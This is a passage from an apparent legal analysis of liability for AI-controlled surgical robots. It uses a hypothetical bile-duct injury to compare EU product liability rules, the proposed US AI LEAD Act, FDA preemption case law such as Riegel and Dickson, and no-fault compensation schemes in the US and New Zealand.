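A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and many countries are late. Reed Smith counted three that had finished by late summer 2026 (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve more with drafts. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). At least four of the 27 member states had therefore finished by early December, and others may have finished in the autumn. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. If a country misses the deadline, a patient generally can't sue a company under the directive itself, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

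National laws will also differ, because the directive lets member states decide whether a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, list Germany and the Netherlands among the countries keeping this defence, while Finland's draft omits it. Model developers may rely on it often, because a trained model can behave in ways its developer did not expect. The defence would not help much in the gallbladder case, since the developer's staff had seen the drop in pauses.

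The directive covers manufacturers and some other businesses in the supply chain, but not careless treatment by a hospital or surgeon. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member argued that the EU's AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

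After the withdrawal, EU law helps European patients get evidence from the two companies but not from the hospital or the surgeon, so their lawyers may concentrate on the companies even when the hospital was more at fault. In some countries, national law may help patients get evidence from the hospital and the surgeon.

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would create a federal claim against AI developers. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025. The bill would let an injured person sue a developer for careless design, for inadequate warnings, for breaking an explicit promise about the product, or for selling a product in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. The last claim would not require proof of carelessness.

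The bill defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, so the term would cover both the model developer and the device maker. Its definition of design includes the choice of training data, testing and fine-tuning (further training for a particular use), as well as "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the product. A developer therefore could not argue that a behaviour was not part of the design merely because no engineer had chosen it.

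Under the bill, a hospital would count as a deployer, meaning someone who uses or operates the system. It would generally be liable only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. But if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the patient could hold the hospital liable in its place, even if the hospital had done nothing wrong.

The bill is much less clear about products with two developers. It refers to "the developer" as if each product had only one, and it does not mention the component supplier rule. If the device maker were bankrupt and the model developer were not, a court would have to decide which one the hospital was standing in for. The section on shared fault covers only a developer and a deployer. It also makes each jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm that its own conduct caused, which combines two rules that normally exclude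 each other.

The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee. In late August 2026, the page *AI LEAD Act* on the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk still listed it only as introduced. Like the RISE Act, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### How the companies might divide the loss

Even if both companies are liable, a court has to divide the loss between them. In *AI Liability Along the Value Chain*, published in the *Journal of Tort Law*, Beatriz Botero Arcila separates the life of an AI system into programming, fine-tuning and implementation, and notes that a different company may handle each stage. Botero Arcila would have courts consider the parties' relative expertise, the foreseeability of the use, the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient, the context in which the system operates, and how far each party contributed to the harm.

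These factors do not all favour the same side in the gallbladder case. The device maker knew more about surgery, and its robot made the cut, but the developer knew more about the change in the model and knew how the model was being used. The surgical context calls for more care from both. The most efficient safety measure could be the device maker's compulsory stop, at $200,000, or one more sentence in the developer's release notes, which would have cost almost nothing. The stop would have been more reliable, since the sentence could help only if somebody acted on it. A jury could reasonably assign the device maker the larger share of the loss, but the factors have no set weights, so another jury might split the loss evenly.

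Developer liability could be strict or based on negligence. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that negligence should be the main basis for claims against developers of general-purpose models. He prefers a flexible standard of reasonable care to rules written for products because these models have so many uses and change so quickly. He also thinks product liability might not cover some models, such as those a developer releases openly or uses only internally.

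His other main argument is that strict liability can keep a useful model off the market because the developer receives only part of the model's benefits. Suppose a new model would do $100 million of good, of which the developer would receive $10 million, and cause $20 million of harm that reasonable precautions could not prevent. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would not release the model, although society would be better off with it. Under negligence, a court can count the benefits to other people when it decides whether releasing the model was reasonable. John McGinnis, a Northwestern law professor quoted in JURIST, makes the related argument against strict liability that courts see the injured person but not the many people an AI system helped.

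This argument is weaker for surgical robots than for many other uses of AI. Hospitals pay for the robots, and a device maker can pay the developer more for a model that improves surgery, so the developer can receive a fair part of the benefit. The developer can also charge medical customers extra to cover the risk. Strict product liability also requires a defect, so developers would not have to pay for all harm.

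Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence is hard to prove against a developer. He would let a patient's case go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model clearly performed less safely than people can legitimately expect, or behaved much as a human wrongdoer would. A model that cut the wrong duct might not meet that test, because competent surgeons occasionally make the same mistake.

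He also warns that the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose risks. The gallbladder developer could have protected itself by never measuring the pauses, since there would then be no record of what its staff knew. This is probably the most serious problem with making developers share liability, because their knowledge is one of the main reasons for doing so. Courts can reduce the problem by asking what a careful developer would have found out, but they cannot easily identify a test that nobody ran. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability is not enough and that government or independent experts should check whether developers are investigating the risks properly.

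Mozilla (2025) takes a middle position in a report on civil liability along the AI value chain. The companies would share liability if the patient could show fault, but the law would ease or shift the burden of proof, give patients better access to evidence, and in some cases apply a stricter rule.

### Unforeseen uses, open models and fine-tuning

Holding a developer liable for a use it never imagined seems unfair, so liability could be limited to uses the developer knew about or should have expected. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg argue that a developer should generally not be liable for risks that come only from the customer's particular use, unless it failed to warn about known limitations. The developer in the gallbladder case comes close to that exception because it knew about both the use and the change.

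Some developers might respond by writing "not for medical use" into their licences. That clause should help protect a developer if a customer hides what it is building, but it should offer very little protection if the developer knowingly keeps supplying a surgical robot company. Under the EU directive, no contract between companies can take away the patient's claim.

Openly released models are a harder case. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download a copy and build it into a robot. The developer may not know who has done so, cannot recall or correct the copies, and may have earned nothing from them. *Garcia* suggests that an American court would not treat publicly available technology as a supplied component. The EU directive excludes free and open-source software, but only if its maker develops or supplies it outside a commercial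 activity. A university lab that shares a model would probably qualify, but a chip company that gives one away to sell more chips might not. Januschewsky, who runs a small business and writes about software, suspects that the commercial setting matters more than whether the software is free.

Releasing a model openly gives the developer a good excuse for not warning a customer it had never heard of, but a weaker one for a dangerous flaw it could have found before release. Fully exempting open models would also let companies supply models for medical robots without any liability, while still profiting from related products.

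Developers have their strongest objection to sharing liability when another company has fine-tuned the model. The device maker in the gallbladder case trained the model on surgical recordings, so the model inside the robot was no longer the one the developer had released. Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that fine-tuning can change what a model does and how it fails, and that the law should not treat fine-tuning as ordinary use. Zhang would base liability mainly on who controls the model's capabilities. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a general-purpose model becomes its manufacturer under the EU directive. They would judge whether a modification is substantial partly by how much computing power the company used and partly by whether the change created or increased a risk.

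The original developer may still be liable despite both arguments. Under the directive, a company that modifies a product takes over the role of manufacturer if the change was outside the original manufacturer's control. A developer that invites its customers to fine-tune the model has arguably consented to their changes and so kept that control. The AI LEAD Act goes further, because its exemption for substantial modifications does not apply to changes that the developer authorised or could reasonably have anticipated.

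The more practical question is how to tell whose training caused the harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering which company holds each layer of an AI system, so that the company that controls a layer can be held liable for its failures. This could work for separate parts such as a camera program and a speed limit, but when two companies have trained the same weights, their work cannot usefully be divided into layers. Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping the base model and testing whether it produces the same fault. This test may reveal little for surgery, because a base model that was not trained on operations may fail to do the task at all.

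The gallbladder case allows a better comparison because the device maker gave the old and new versions the same surgical fine-tuning, so the main difference between them is the developer's update. If repeated replays of the operation showed that the old version usually paused before the wrong duct and the new one usually did not, the update very likely changed the robot's behaviour. That would rebut the developer's argument that the fine-tuning was to blame, though it would not show that the model was defective.

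### The gallbladder case in Europe and the United States

Suppose first that the operation took place in Germany, with a robot sold after the new rules took effect. The patient sues both companies and asks for the developer's tests of the pauses, the drafts of its release notes and the device maker's replay of the 400 operations. The claim is plausible enough for a court to order disclosure. The robot is probably defective, since it could cut a duct it had wrongly identified without first having to stop. The companies would deny that there was an obvious malfunction, because the surgeon had approved the same target, but the patient could rely instead on the presumption for technically complex cases.

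The claim against the developer is less certain. The developer would argue that the model worked well and that the robot's defect was the missing stop, a design choice by the device maker. The patient would reply that the developer supplied this model for a known surgical use and described a loss of caution as an improvement. The directive requires courts to consider how a company presents its product, including its instructions, so a misleading release note can count toward finding a model defective. The patient's argument seems slightly stronger to me, but a court could decide either way.

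If the court sided with the patient and the device maker were bankrupt, the patient could collect the full $2 million from the developer. The developer could seek contributions from the hospital and the surgeon under German law, but it would probably still pay well over the $400,000 the jury assigned it in the earlier illustration.

In the United States, the patient's claim would first have to survive a motion to dismiss. A court that followed *Garcia* might let it proceed if the patient alleged that the developer had supplied the model and helped fit it to the robot. But this developer did not help fit the model to the robot, and a court that followed *Bowman* could dismiss the claim immediately. A negligence claim fits the developer's conduct better, since its main failing was a vague warning, but the component supplier rule may defeat that claim too.

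The developer would also dispute causation. The device maker did nothing after reading that the new version paused less, so a fuller note might not have changed its behaviour. The patient could answer that the missing detail, similar objects lying close together, describes two bile ducts side by side, and that it would have given an engineer good reason to recheck the eleven unusual patients in the replay.

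If the patient won against all four parties and the device maker were bankrupt, holding the developer liable would increase what the patient collects even in a state where each party owes only its own share. The patient would collect $1 million, compared with $750,000 if the developer were excused and the jury divided its share among the others. To win against all four, the patient's lawyers would need the developer's internal test results, which they could probably get in an American court only after the judge refused to dismiss the claim.

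## The view that federal device approval should limit lawsuits

Every claim discussed so far depends on an American jury being allowed to decide whether the robot was safe enough. For some medical devices, federal law doesn't let juries decide this because the FDA already has. This is called preemption, which means that federal law displaces state law, including injury claims. Its supporters mostly argue that a courtroom is a bad place to judge the design of a medical device, whoever made it.

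The best argument for this view resembles McGinnis's argument against strict liability, that courts never hear from the people a product has helped. Suppose surgeons cut the common bile duct in 3 of every 1,000 gallbladder operations and a robot does so in 2. The robot spares one patient in every thousand, but nobody can tell which one, so that patient never testifies. The two it injures can sue, and each can point to a design change that would have prevented the injury. A compulsory stop before each cut might be such a change, but it would also keep every other patient under anaesthetic a little longer. A jury that hears from one injured patient will tend to give too little weight to that extra time under anaesthetic.

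The FDA's statute requires it to consider both groups by weighing a device's probable benefits against its probable risks. The agency once authorised a heart pump for children even though fewer than half of those who used it survived, presumably because their chances without it were worse. It also makes one decision for the whole country, whereas a jury in one state might blame a robot for pausing too rarely and a jury in another might blame the same robot for pausing during a bleed.

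### The preemption clause and the three routes to market

The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device introduced in 1970, was linked to serious infections and several deaths. California and some other states responded by regulating medical devices themselves. Congress then passed the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which put the FDA in charge of regulating devices. The law's preemption clause, 21 U.S.C. 360k(a), bars states from imposing requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal requirements for it and that concern safety, effectiveness or anything else the federal requirements cover.

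The clause does not mention lawsuits, so courts had to decide whether a state's ordinary injury law counts as a "requirement", and which FDA decisions create federal requirements for a particular device. The answer to the second question depends on how the device reached the market.

The Amendments sort devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, need only meet general rules. Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, must usually also meet special controls, which are rules the FDA writes for one type of device. Class III contains the riskiest devices, such as replacement heart valves.

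Premarket approval is the full review for Class III devices. The manufacturer submits its studies, a complete description of the device and how it is made, and the proposed label. The FDA approves the device only if it finds a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. After that, the manufacturer needs the agency's permission for any change that would affect either.

To clear a device through the 510(k) route, the FDA only has to find that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In the 1980s the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review and 1,200 on a premarket approval. In 2005 it cleared 3,148 devices through 510(k) and granted 32 premarket approvals.

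Congress created the De Novo route in 1997 for devices with low to moderate risk and no equivalent on the market. The manufacturer must show that general and special controls provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Once the FDA has classified the first device of a type, competitors can use the 510(k) route by comparing their own devices with it.

### Lohr, Buckman and Riegel

The Supreme Court case *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996) concerned a pacemaker lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart. The FDA had cleared Medtronic's lead through the 510(k) process in 1982 but said that the clearance did not endorse the lead's safety. Lora Lohr received one of the leads in 1987. Her pacemaker failed three years later, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defect in the lead had probably caused the failure.

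Medtronic argued that the clause blocked her lawsuit, but the Court disagreed. It reasoned that 510(k) review compares one device with another and does not require a device to take any particular form. The FDA's manufacturing and labelling rules did not help Medtronic either, because they applied to almost all devices. But five of the nine justices also thought that state injury law could impose "requirements", so a more thorough kind of FDA review might still block a claim.

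*Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) was about deceiving the FDA. AcroMed wanted to sell bone screws for spinal surgery, but the FDA twice refused to clear them. AcroMed applied again with the help of a consultant, the Buckman Company, this time describing the screws as meant for arm and leg bones. The FDA cleared them, and surgeons used them in spines. Patients who blamed the screws for their injuries sued Buckman, arguing that the screws would never have reached the market if the FDA had known the truth.

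The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the patients, without relying on the preemption clause. It held that their claims conflicted with the FDA's power to investigate and punish fraud. If state juries could punish it too, applicants might protect themselves by submitting far more documents than the agency needs. The patients' claims also existed only because of the federal approval system, whereas the claims in Lohr had relied on a manufacturer's ordinary duty of care.

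In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the Supreme Court applied the clause to a device with premarket approval. In 1996 a doctor used a Medtronic balloon catheter to widen Charles Riegel's coronary artery. The label advised against using the catheter in heavily calcified arteries like his and against inflating it beyond eight atmospheres. The doctor inflated it to ten atmospheres, and it burst on the fifth inflation. Riegel needed life support and an emergency bypass.

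The Court held, by eight votes to one, that the clause blocked the claims. Premarket approval creates federal requirements for the individual device because the manufacturer must make it almost exactly as the FDA approved it. New York's negligence and strict liability rules also imposed requirements, since a verdict that the catheter should have been safer would in effect require a different catheter. Justice Scalia added that a jury "sees only the cost of a more dangerous design".

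The Supreme Court reaffirmed this reasoning in June 2026 in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*, a case about Roundup, a weedkiller whose label the Environmental Protection Agency had approved without a cancer warning. The pesticide statute has a preemption clause nearly identical to the one for medical devices. Seven justices called *Riegel* "dispositive" and held that a Missouri jury could not require the warning. Cooper's *District Court Recognizes Loper Bright Does Not Undermine Basis for Express-Preemption Defense* reports a ruling that the Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision leaves device preemption intact. That decision told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of statutes, which had created another possible way to avoid *Riegel*.

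### The claims that survive

*Riegel* allows parallel claims, in which the patient alleges that the manufacturer broke a federal requirement. If the FDA approved a robot with a force sensor of a certain accuracy and the company shipped a less accurate one, a state can award damages without adding anything to federal law. But under *Buckman*, the patient can't sue merely to enforce an FDA rule. The same conduct must break both a federal rule and a duty that exists independently under state law, which is difficult to show for a device made exactly as approved.

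Few claims may survive federal device approval, as a New York case about a cochlear implant illustrates. Fluid allegedly leaked into a child's implant and short-circuited it. The family's standard product liability claims failed in a March 2026 decision because the implant had premarket approval, according to Reed Smith's *The Narrow Gap Is Not Wide Enough for Wieder*.

Some judges allow more claims to proceed. In *DiToto v. Nevro*, decided in Maryland in May 2026, a federal judge let a patient proceed with claims that the maker of an approved device had under-reported injuries to the FDA, trained users badly and broken its promises about the device. The judge also accepted, at this early stage, that the device's failure could be evidence of a manufacturing defect. Reed Smith's *DiToto Is a Total Mess* objects that a failure does not prove a departure from FDA specifications, and that the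 reporting claim is in substance a *Buckman* claim. The firm, which defends device companies, still finds the claim about promises plausible, since the FDA may never have approved what a sales representative said.

Patients usually also have to describe the violation in some detail before a court will let them see the manufacturer's documents, and much of an approval file is confidential.

### Whether approval is only a minimum

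Justice Ginsburg, who dissented in *Riegel*, found it hard to believe that Congress meant to take away injured patients' state claims without saying so. She noted that Congress passed the Amendments to protect patients after a series of device failures and created no federal compensation for people injured by approved devices. She also quoted a former FDA chief counsel, who in 1997 described approval and state liability as separate layers of protection because even a thorough review can miss a danger. On this view, approval is a minimum standard, and a jury may require more than the FDA did.

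Defenders of preemption reply that premarket approval is not a minimum that manufacturers can freely exceed, because they need permission to change a design, and a change that makes a catheter safer in one way can make it less effective. After approval, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, which can withdraw an approval or order a recall. In *Durnell*, the Supreme Court answered similar worries about slow regulators by listing the pesticide agency's powers to act on new evidence. It also objected to penalising a company afterwards for using the label that the law required.

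This reply is strong where the agency examined the design choice in dispute, but much weaker where it lacked the relevant facts. If the tests behind the gallbladder robot's approval included only eleven patients whose ducts ran side by side, the FDA could not have known much about the danger to such patients. If the company had hidden worse results, *Buckman* would stop a patient from suing it solely for misleading the agency. Preemption therefore depends on the FDA having good information, yet removes one way of challenging that information.

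Warnings also fit the reply badly. An FDA rule lets the manufacturer of an approved device strengthen a warning first and obtain the agency's decision afterwards. But Tauber (2024), writing on the same defence lawyers' blog as Bexis, argues that the rule permits such a change without requiring it, so a state cannot make it compulsory. If that is right, a manufacturer that discovers a new danger could add a warning immediately, but patients could not sue it for waiting. (Researchers have since tried to measure what *Riegel* did to device safety.)

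### A robot whose parts took different routes

A surgical robot may combine arms that the FDA cleared years ago with a new control system that needed premarket approval. The Third Circuit considered a similar combination in a hip replacement in *Shuker v. Smith & Nephew PLC* (2018).

Walter Shuker's surgeon used one hip system but added a metal liner approved for use with another. According to a brief the FDA (2017) filed in the case, the first system's components had 510(k) clearance, while the second system had premarket approval. The Shukers sued after complications, and the court had to decide whether to apply the clause to the whole hip or to the part they blamed.

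In *Shuker v Smith and Nephew* (2018), the appeals court considered the individual part rather than the whole system, noting that the federal definition of a device includes "any component, part, or accessory". Because the Shukers blamed the liner, its premarket approval blocked their main product claims, even though the surgeon had combined it with parts for which the FDA had not approved it. Yeary reports that the court also reopened part of the dispute over claims that had survived preemption, including one about the company's promotion of the liner for the unapproved combination.

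A patient could sue over a badly fitted force sensor in a cleared robot arm, but the clause could block a claim that an approved control system selected the wrong duct. Many failures will be harder to assign to one component. Suppose the arm closes its scissors too quickly for the surgeon's pedal to help, and the control system was designed for a slower arm. The patient's lawyers would blame the cleared arm, the company's lawyers would blame the approved software, and the court would have to choose between them before anyone had fully investigated the failure.

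### De Novo devices and software

*Dickson v. Dexcom Inc*, from the Western District of Louisiana, is the most important ruling so far for new types of robot. Katelyn Dickson, who had type 1 diabetes, wore a Dexcom G6, a skin sensor that sends glucose readings to a receiver or phone app and warns the user when the readings are dangerous. In October 2022 her blood sugar dropped and she crashed her car at 65 miles per hour. She alleged that the G6 had failed to warn her. She was pregnant, and the user guide said not to use the device during pregnancy, but her doctor had recommended it.

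The G6 had reached the market through De Novo. In July 2024 Judge James Cain held that its special controls were federal requirements in the sense of *Riegel*. The controls set performance standards for clinical studies and specified what the label must disclose, including how often the device missed an alert. Dickson did not allege that Dexcom had broken these rules, so her claims about the design and label would have imposed additional requirements. The judge gave her another chance to show that new information should have led Dexcom to improve its warning. He dismissed the case in the second ruling, *Dickson v. Dexcom Inc* (2024), because reports of injuries without evidence about their cause were not enough.

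Tauber calls the July decision the first to hold that the clause protects De Novo devices, but acknowledges that most lower courts have read *Lohr* as limiting protection to devices with premarket approval or an exemption for clinical trials. Earlier judges were more cautious. FMG Law's *A De Novo Look at the FDA's De Novo Classification Process* describes *Desch*, in which the court declined to apply preemption at the start of the lawsuit. In *Tuttle*, another case about the G6, the court could not decide because the FDA had not yet published its special controls in the federal regulations. By September 2024, however, Cain could cite a California federal court that had reached the same result.

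*Dickson* is more convincing for glucose monitors than it would be for many other devices, because the G6's special controls were detailed. If the controls for a surgical robot only required companies to validate their software and train users, they would be much more like the general rules that failed to block Lohr's claim. The decision is also hard to limit to De Novo devices, because special controls bind every later device of the same type, including those that competitors bring to market through 510(k). A court that followed *Dickson* consistently might therefore have to block claims over some cleared devices too, which most courts have refused to do since *Lohr*.

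The case also suggests that courts will not treat software inside a medical device separately from the rest of the device. Judge Cain considered the sensor, transmitter and display as one system when he applied the clause. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* reports that courts have been reluctant to treat software sold on its own as a product when it only gives advice, and that they are still working out how to apply product liability to technology that changes through updates. A robot's control software is clearly part of a product, but the version that injures a patient may not be the one the FDA reviewed.

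### Federal action against state AI laws

Since 2025, federal politicians have also tried to limit state AI laws in general. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many of them, with an exception for general laws that treated AI like other technology. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban in July. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

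*Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026), a Bloomberg Government commentary by the lawyer Lena Kempe, argues that the order does not protect companies from injury claims. This seems right, because a president cannot repeal a state's negligence law by executive order, and a duty of care that also applies to ladders and cars is not an AI law in any ordinary sense. Congress could displace such claims, as the RISE Act would, but no federal measure up to December 2026 appears to have removed ordinary injury claims over AI. The 1976 clause still matters far more than the order for a patient injured by a robot.

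### The gallbladder case under each route

Suppose first that the gallbladder robot had premarket approval, and that the approved design had no compulsory stop before each cut. The patient would lose the strongest claim against the device maker, that the robot needed such a stop, because a verdict on that ground would require a different design from the one the FDA approved. Claims about the approved label would probably fail too.

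The update gives the patient a better argument. The robot paused less often after the update, which plausibly affected safety, so the device maker broke a federal rule if it installed the new version without the FDA's permission. State law requires a company to take reasonable care when it changes a product, so the patient could have a parallel claim. *Riegel* also protected a device sold in its approved form, and this robot was no longer in that form. The patient might also sue over what the training course taught about the pauses, and that claim would be stronger if the FDA had never approved that part of the course.

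If the robot was authorised through De Novo, the outcome would depend largely on which case the judge followed. A judge who followed the usual reading of *Lohr* would let the patient bring all the claims. A judge who followed *Dickson* would compare each claim with the special controls. If the controls required a stop pedal but had no rule about stopping before a cut, the device maker would argue that a mandatory stop would be an additional requirement, and the patient would argue that the FDA had never considered the question. The patient could also distinguish *Dickson*, because the plaintiff in that case did not allege that her monitor had changed between its authorisation and her crash.

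The patient has the best legal position if the robot reached the market through 510(k). Under *Lohr*, the claims about the missing stop, the warnings and the update could all normally go to a jury. This scenario is realistic, since *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Health Care* (Griffin, 2021) lists three surgical robots that reached the market this way in 2018 and 2019, two for examining lungs and one for knee replacements. A completely new type of robot could not use 510(k), but its later competitors could.

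A product's regulatory route can change during its life. Tandem obtained premarket approval for one version of its t:slim insulin pump in 2018, a De Novo classification for another in 2019 and 510(k) clearance for a software update in 2020. Two patients injured by similar versions of a robot could therefore have very different rights. A defender of preemption would accept this, reasoning that a company that chose a lighter review should not get the protection that comes with a full one.

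### When the FDA accepts a change in advance

In December 2022 Congress expressly authorized the FDA to accept predetermined change control plans. In its guidance for AI devices, the FDA recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how they will be developed and tested, and assess their risks. Manufacturers can use these plans for both cleared and approved devices, but the plans matter most to preemption when the device has premarket approval.

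Suppose the FDA had approved such a plan for the gallbladder robot and the device maker followed it exactly. The company would argue that the plan was part of the approval, so a jury could not demand more testing than the plan required. The patient would answer that the FDA reviewed a procedure for producing future versions and never saw this one. *Riegel* relied on the agency's judgment that the approved form of a device was reasonably safe, but this version did not exist when the FDA made its decision. No court appears to have settled the question.

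A sensible court would look at how specific the plan was. If the plan required the new version to make no more errors than the old one in patients with side-by-side ducts, the FDA had considered the risk to these patients and set a limit. The update would have violated the plan by making one more error in these patients, which could support a parallel claim. If the plan required only that overall performance not decline, the update complied, and the device maker would claim full protection even though the FDA had never examined the danger that injured this patient.

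Companies would therefore have a reason to propose vague plans, which are harder to violate and give patients fewer promises to enforce. Courts could reduce this incentive by protecting only changes that the plan described and tested in detail. They would also have to check whether the plan covered changes made by the model developer. For example, a device maker's plan for retraining a model on its own surgical recordings might not cover a new base model from another company.

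### Whether the model developer could use the defence

The model developer may be able to rely on the clause even though it never applied to the FDA, because the clause limits what states can require of "a device" and does not say that only the applicant may rely on it. Since the definition of a device includes its components, the developer could argue that its model was part of an approved robot. A verdict that the model should have paused more often would then require a change to that robot, whichever company had to pay. *Shuker* would help the developer with the first step of this argument, because it treated a component as a device in its own right.

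The patient's best reply is that the FDA approved the robot's use of a particular version of the model and imposed no requirements on the developer's general business. A claim that the developer wrote misleading release notes for a commercial customer concerns the developer's own conduct and seems less connected to the device than a claim about the model's design. The developer would also struggle to rely on the approval if it did not cover the new version. A voluntary master file would not solve this, because it does not authorise anything.

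Courts have good reason to be careful about extending this protection to the developer of a general-purpose model. A device maker receives protection from lawsuits, but it must also report injuries, follow its approved specifications and seek permission for changes, and a patient can sometimes sue if it doesn't. This kind of suit, called a parallel claim, would be almost impossible to bring against a developer with few or no such duties, so the developer could end up with more protection than the company that went through the review.

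### Who pays when the device maker is protected

Preemption does not usually protect the surgeon or the hospital, because a claim that they supervised carelessly or failed to read an incident report does not require a change to the device. In the earlier example, the device maker bore 50% of the $2 million loss, the developer and the hospital 20% each, and the surgeon 10%. If federal law protects the device maker, the others generally cannot make it pay its $1 million share, because a company that is not liable to the patient normally owes no contribution to the other defendants.

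Under joint and several liability, the developer and the hospital would each end up paying $800,000 and the surgeon $400,000. If the developer were protected too, the hospital would pay about $1.33 million and the surgeon about $670,000. In a state where each party owes only its own share and juries may assign fault to protected companies, the patient would collect $1 million if the developer were not protected and $600,000 if it were, as under the RISE Act.

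These figures assume someone at the hospital was careless. Suppose instead that the staff had acted on the incident report, and the surgeon had X-rayed the ducts, approved the right target and pressed the pedal as fast as anyone could. If both companies were protected and had broken no federal rule, the patient would have no claim against anyone. Health insurance might pay for the reconstructive surgery, but the patient would probably have to bear much of the lost income and the cost of living with a damaged liver.

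## The view that patients should be paid without proof of fault

Supporters of no-fault compensation think the gallbladder patient should be paid even if nobody is legally liable. Under a no-fault scheme, patients have to show that treatment caused their injury, but not that anyone was careless or that the robot was defective.

Even patients with good legal claims can go unpaid. Suppose a robot tears a patient's bowel, causing a loss of $80,000. The patient's lawyers would need an expert on surgery and another on AI models, and they might have to replay the operation on software that belongs to one of the defendants. If this costs $150,000, no sensible lawyer will take the case. A $2 million claim is worth bringing, but American injury lawyers commonly keep about a third of what they win, and the case can take years while four defendants blame each other.

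In *Machines Without Principals* (2014), the law professor David Vladeck argues that lawsuits over products become much more expensive as the products become more complex. He suggests that Toyota may have settled lawsuits over cars that accelerated suddenly because fighting each one, even successfully, would have cost more than settling. He thinks the money is better spent on injured people than on lawyers and experts.

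### The American vaccine fund

The United States already has a no-fault fund for vaccine injuries, which Congress created in 1986. An injured person files a petition in the US Court of Federal Claims, where officials called special masters decide it without a jury. A table lists the recognised injuries for each vaccine. If the petitioner's injury meets the table's conditions, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it, unless the government proves another cause. For other injuries, the petitioner must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused the injury.

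As the Congressional Research Service explains, petitioners do not have to prove the manufacturer was at fault, and awards come from a trust fund that manufacturers finance through a tax. PolicyRisk puts the tax at $0.75 a dose. In return, manufacturers get substantial protection from lawsuits.

HRSA, the agency that runs the program, reports in *Data & Statistics* (2026) that by August 2026, 13,310 petitions had ended in compensation and 13,360 in dismissal. Petitions take two to three years to decide on average. In the 2025 fiscal year, the fund paid petitioners $142.9 million, or about $138,000 per award. It also paid $63.8 million to lawyers, some of whom had lost their cases. That was 31% of the money paid out, compared with about 3% in 1991. These figures exclude the running costs of the court and the agency. Even when petitioners don't have to prove fault, there is evidently still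 much to dispute, including what caused the injury.

A robot fund would need a much larger levy than the vaccine fund. HRSA counts 11,050 compensated petitions against 5.65 billion vaccine doses, or about two per million. Suppose a robot cuts the common bile duct in 2 of every 1,000 gallbladder operations, as in the earlier example, and the average injury costs $500,000. The levy would have to be $1,000 per operation. Surgeons who operate by hand and cut the duct in 3 of every 1,000 operations would pay no levy, and their insurers would pay only for careless mistakes. A fund for robots alone could therefore push hospitals toward the more dangerous method.

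### New Zealand's accident scheme

New Zealand avoids that problem with a scheme that covers injuries from all kinds of medical treatment, along with most other accidents. The state-owned Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) runs the scheme, and people generally cannot sue for compensation for an injury it covers. According to Australia's Actuaries Institute, the scheme's money comes from levies, government funding and investment income. Hospitals and device makers do not pay more when they injure a patient.

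ACC covers a treatment injury only if a registered health professional gave or directed the treatment and there is a clear causal link between the treatment and the injury. It does not cover harm that is a normal or inevitable part of the treatment, such as the incision itself. In the year to June 2025, ACC accepted 17,768 treatment injury claims and declined 6,070, according to its *Your Official Information Act request* (2025). It paid out NZ$411.5 million on treatment injuries that year, about four times as much as ten years earlier. The number of accepted claims roughly doubled over the same period, but a year's payments can include money for injuries accepted many years before.

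An earlier response from February, ACC's *Your Official Information Act request* (2025), covers surgery. ACC accepted about 80% of the surgical claims that patients lodged from 2019 to 2024, including 119 for bile duct injuries. It refused claims most often because it found no injury or no causal link. Patients who received weekly payments for lost earnings waited an average of 136 days for the first one, and the longest wait was over 1,800 days.

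The decision itself comes sooner, after an average of 39 days for complicated claims, which include treatment injuries, according to ACC's *Injury claim statistics*. The whole scheme has about 4,700 staff and accepted 2.1 million new claims in 2025, most of them simple, which gives a rough idea of its running costs.

Two of ACC's rules could exclude some patients injured by robots. If a patient agreed in writing to join a clinical trial, ACC covers them only if an approved ethics committee was satisfied that the trial was not mainly for the benefit of the product's manufacturer or distributor. A device maker's first trial of a new robot might fail that test. The other rule requires a health professional. A surgeon supervising a level-3 robot meets this requirement, but a care robot working alone in someone's home might not.

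### Compulsory insurance

A government could instead require device makers and model developers to carry insurance before anyone uses their robots on patients. The companies would pay the premiums and probably recover the cost through the robot's price. The American Medical Association has similarly called for AI companies to carry adequate insurance.

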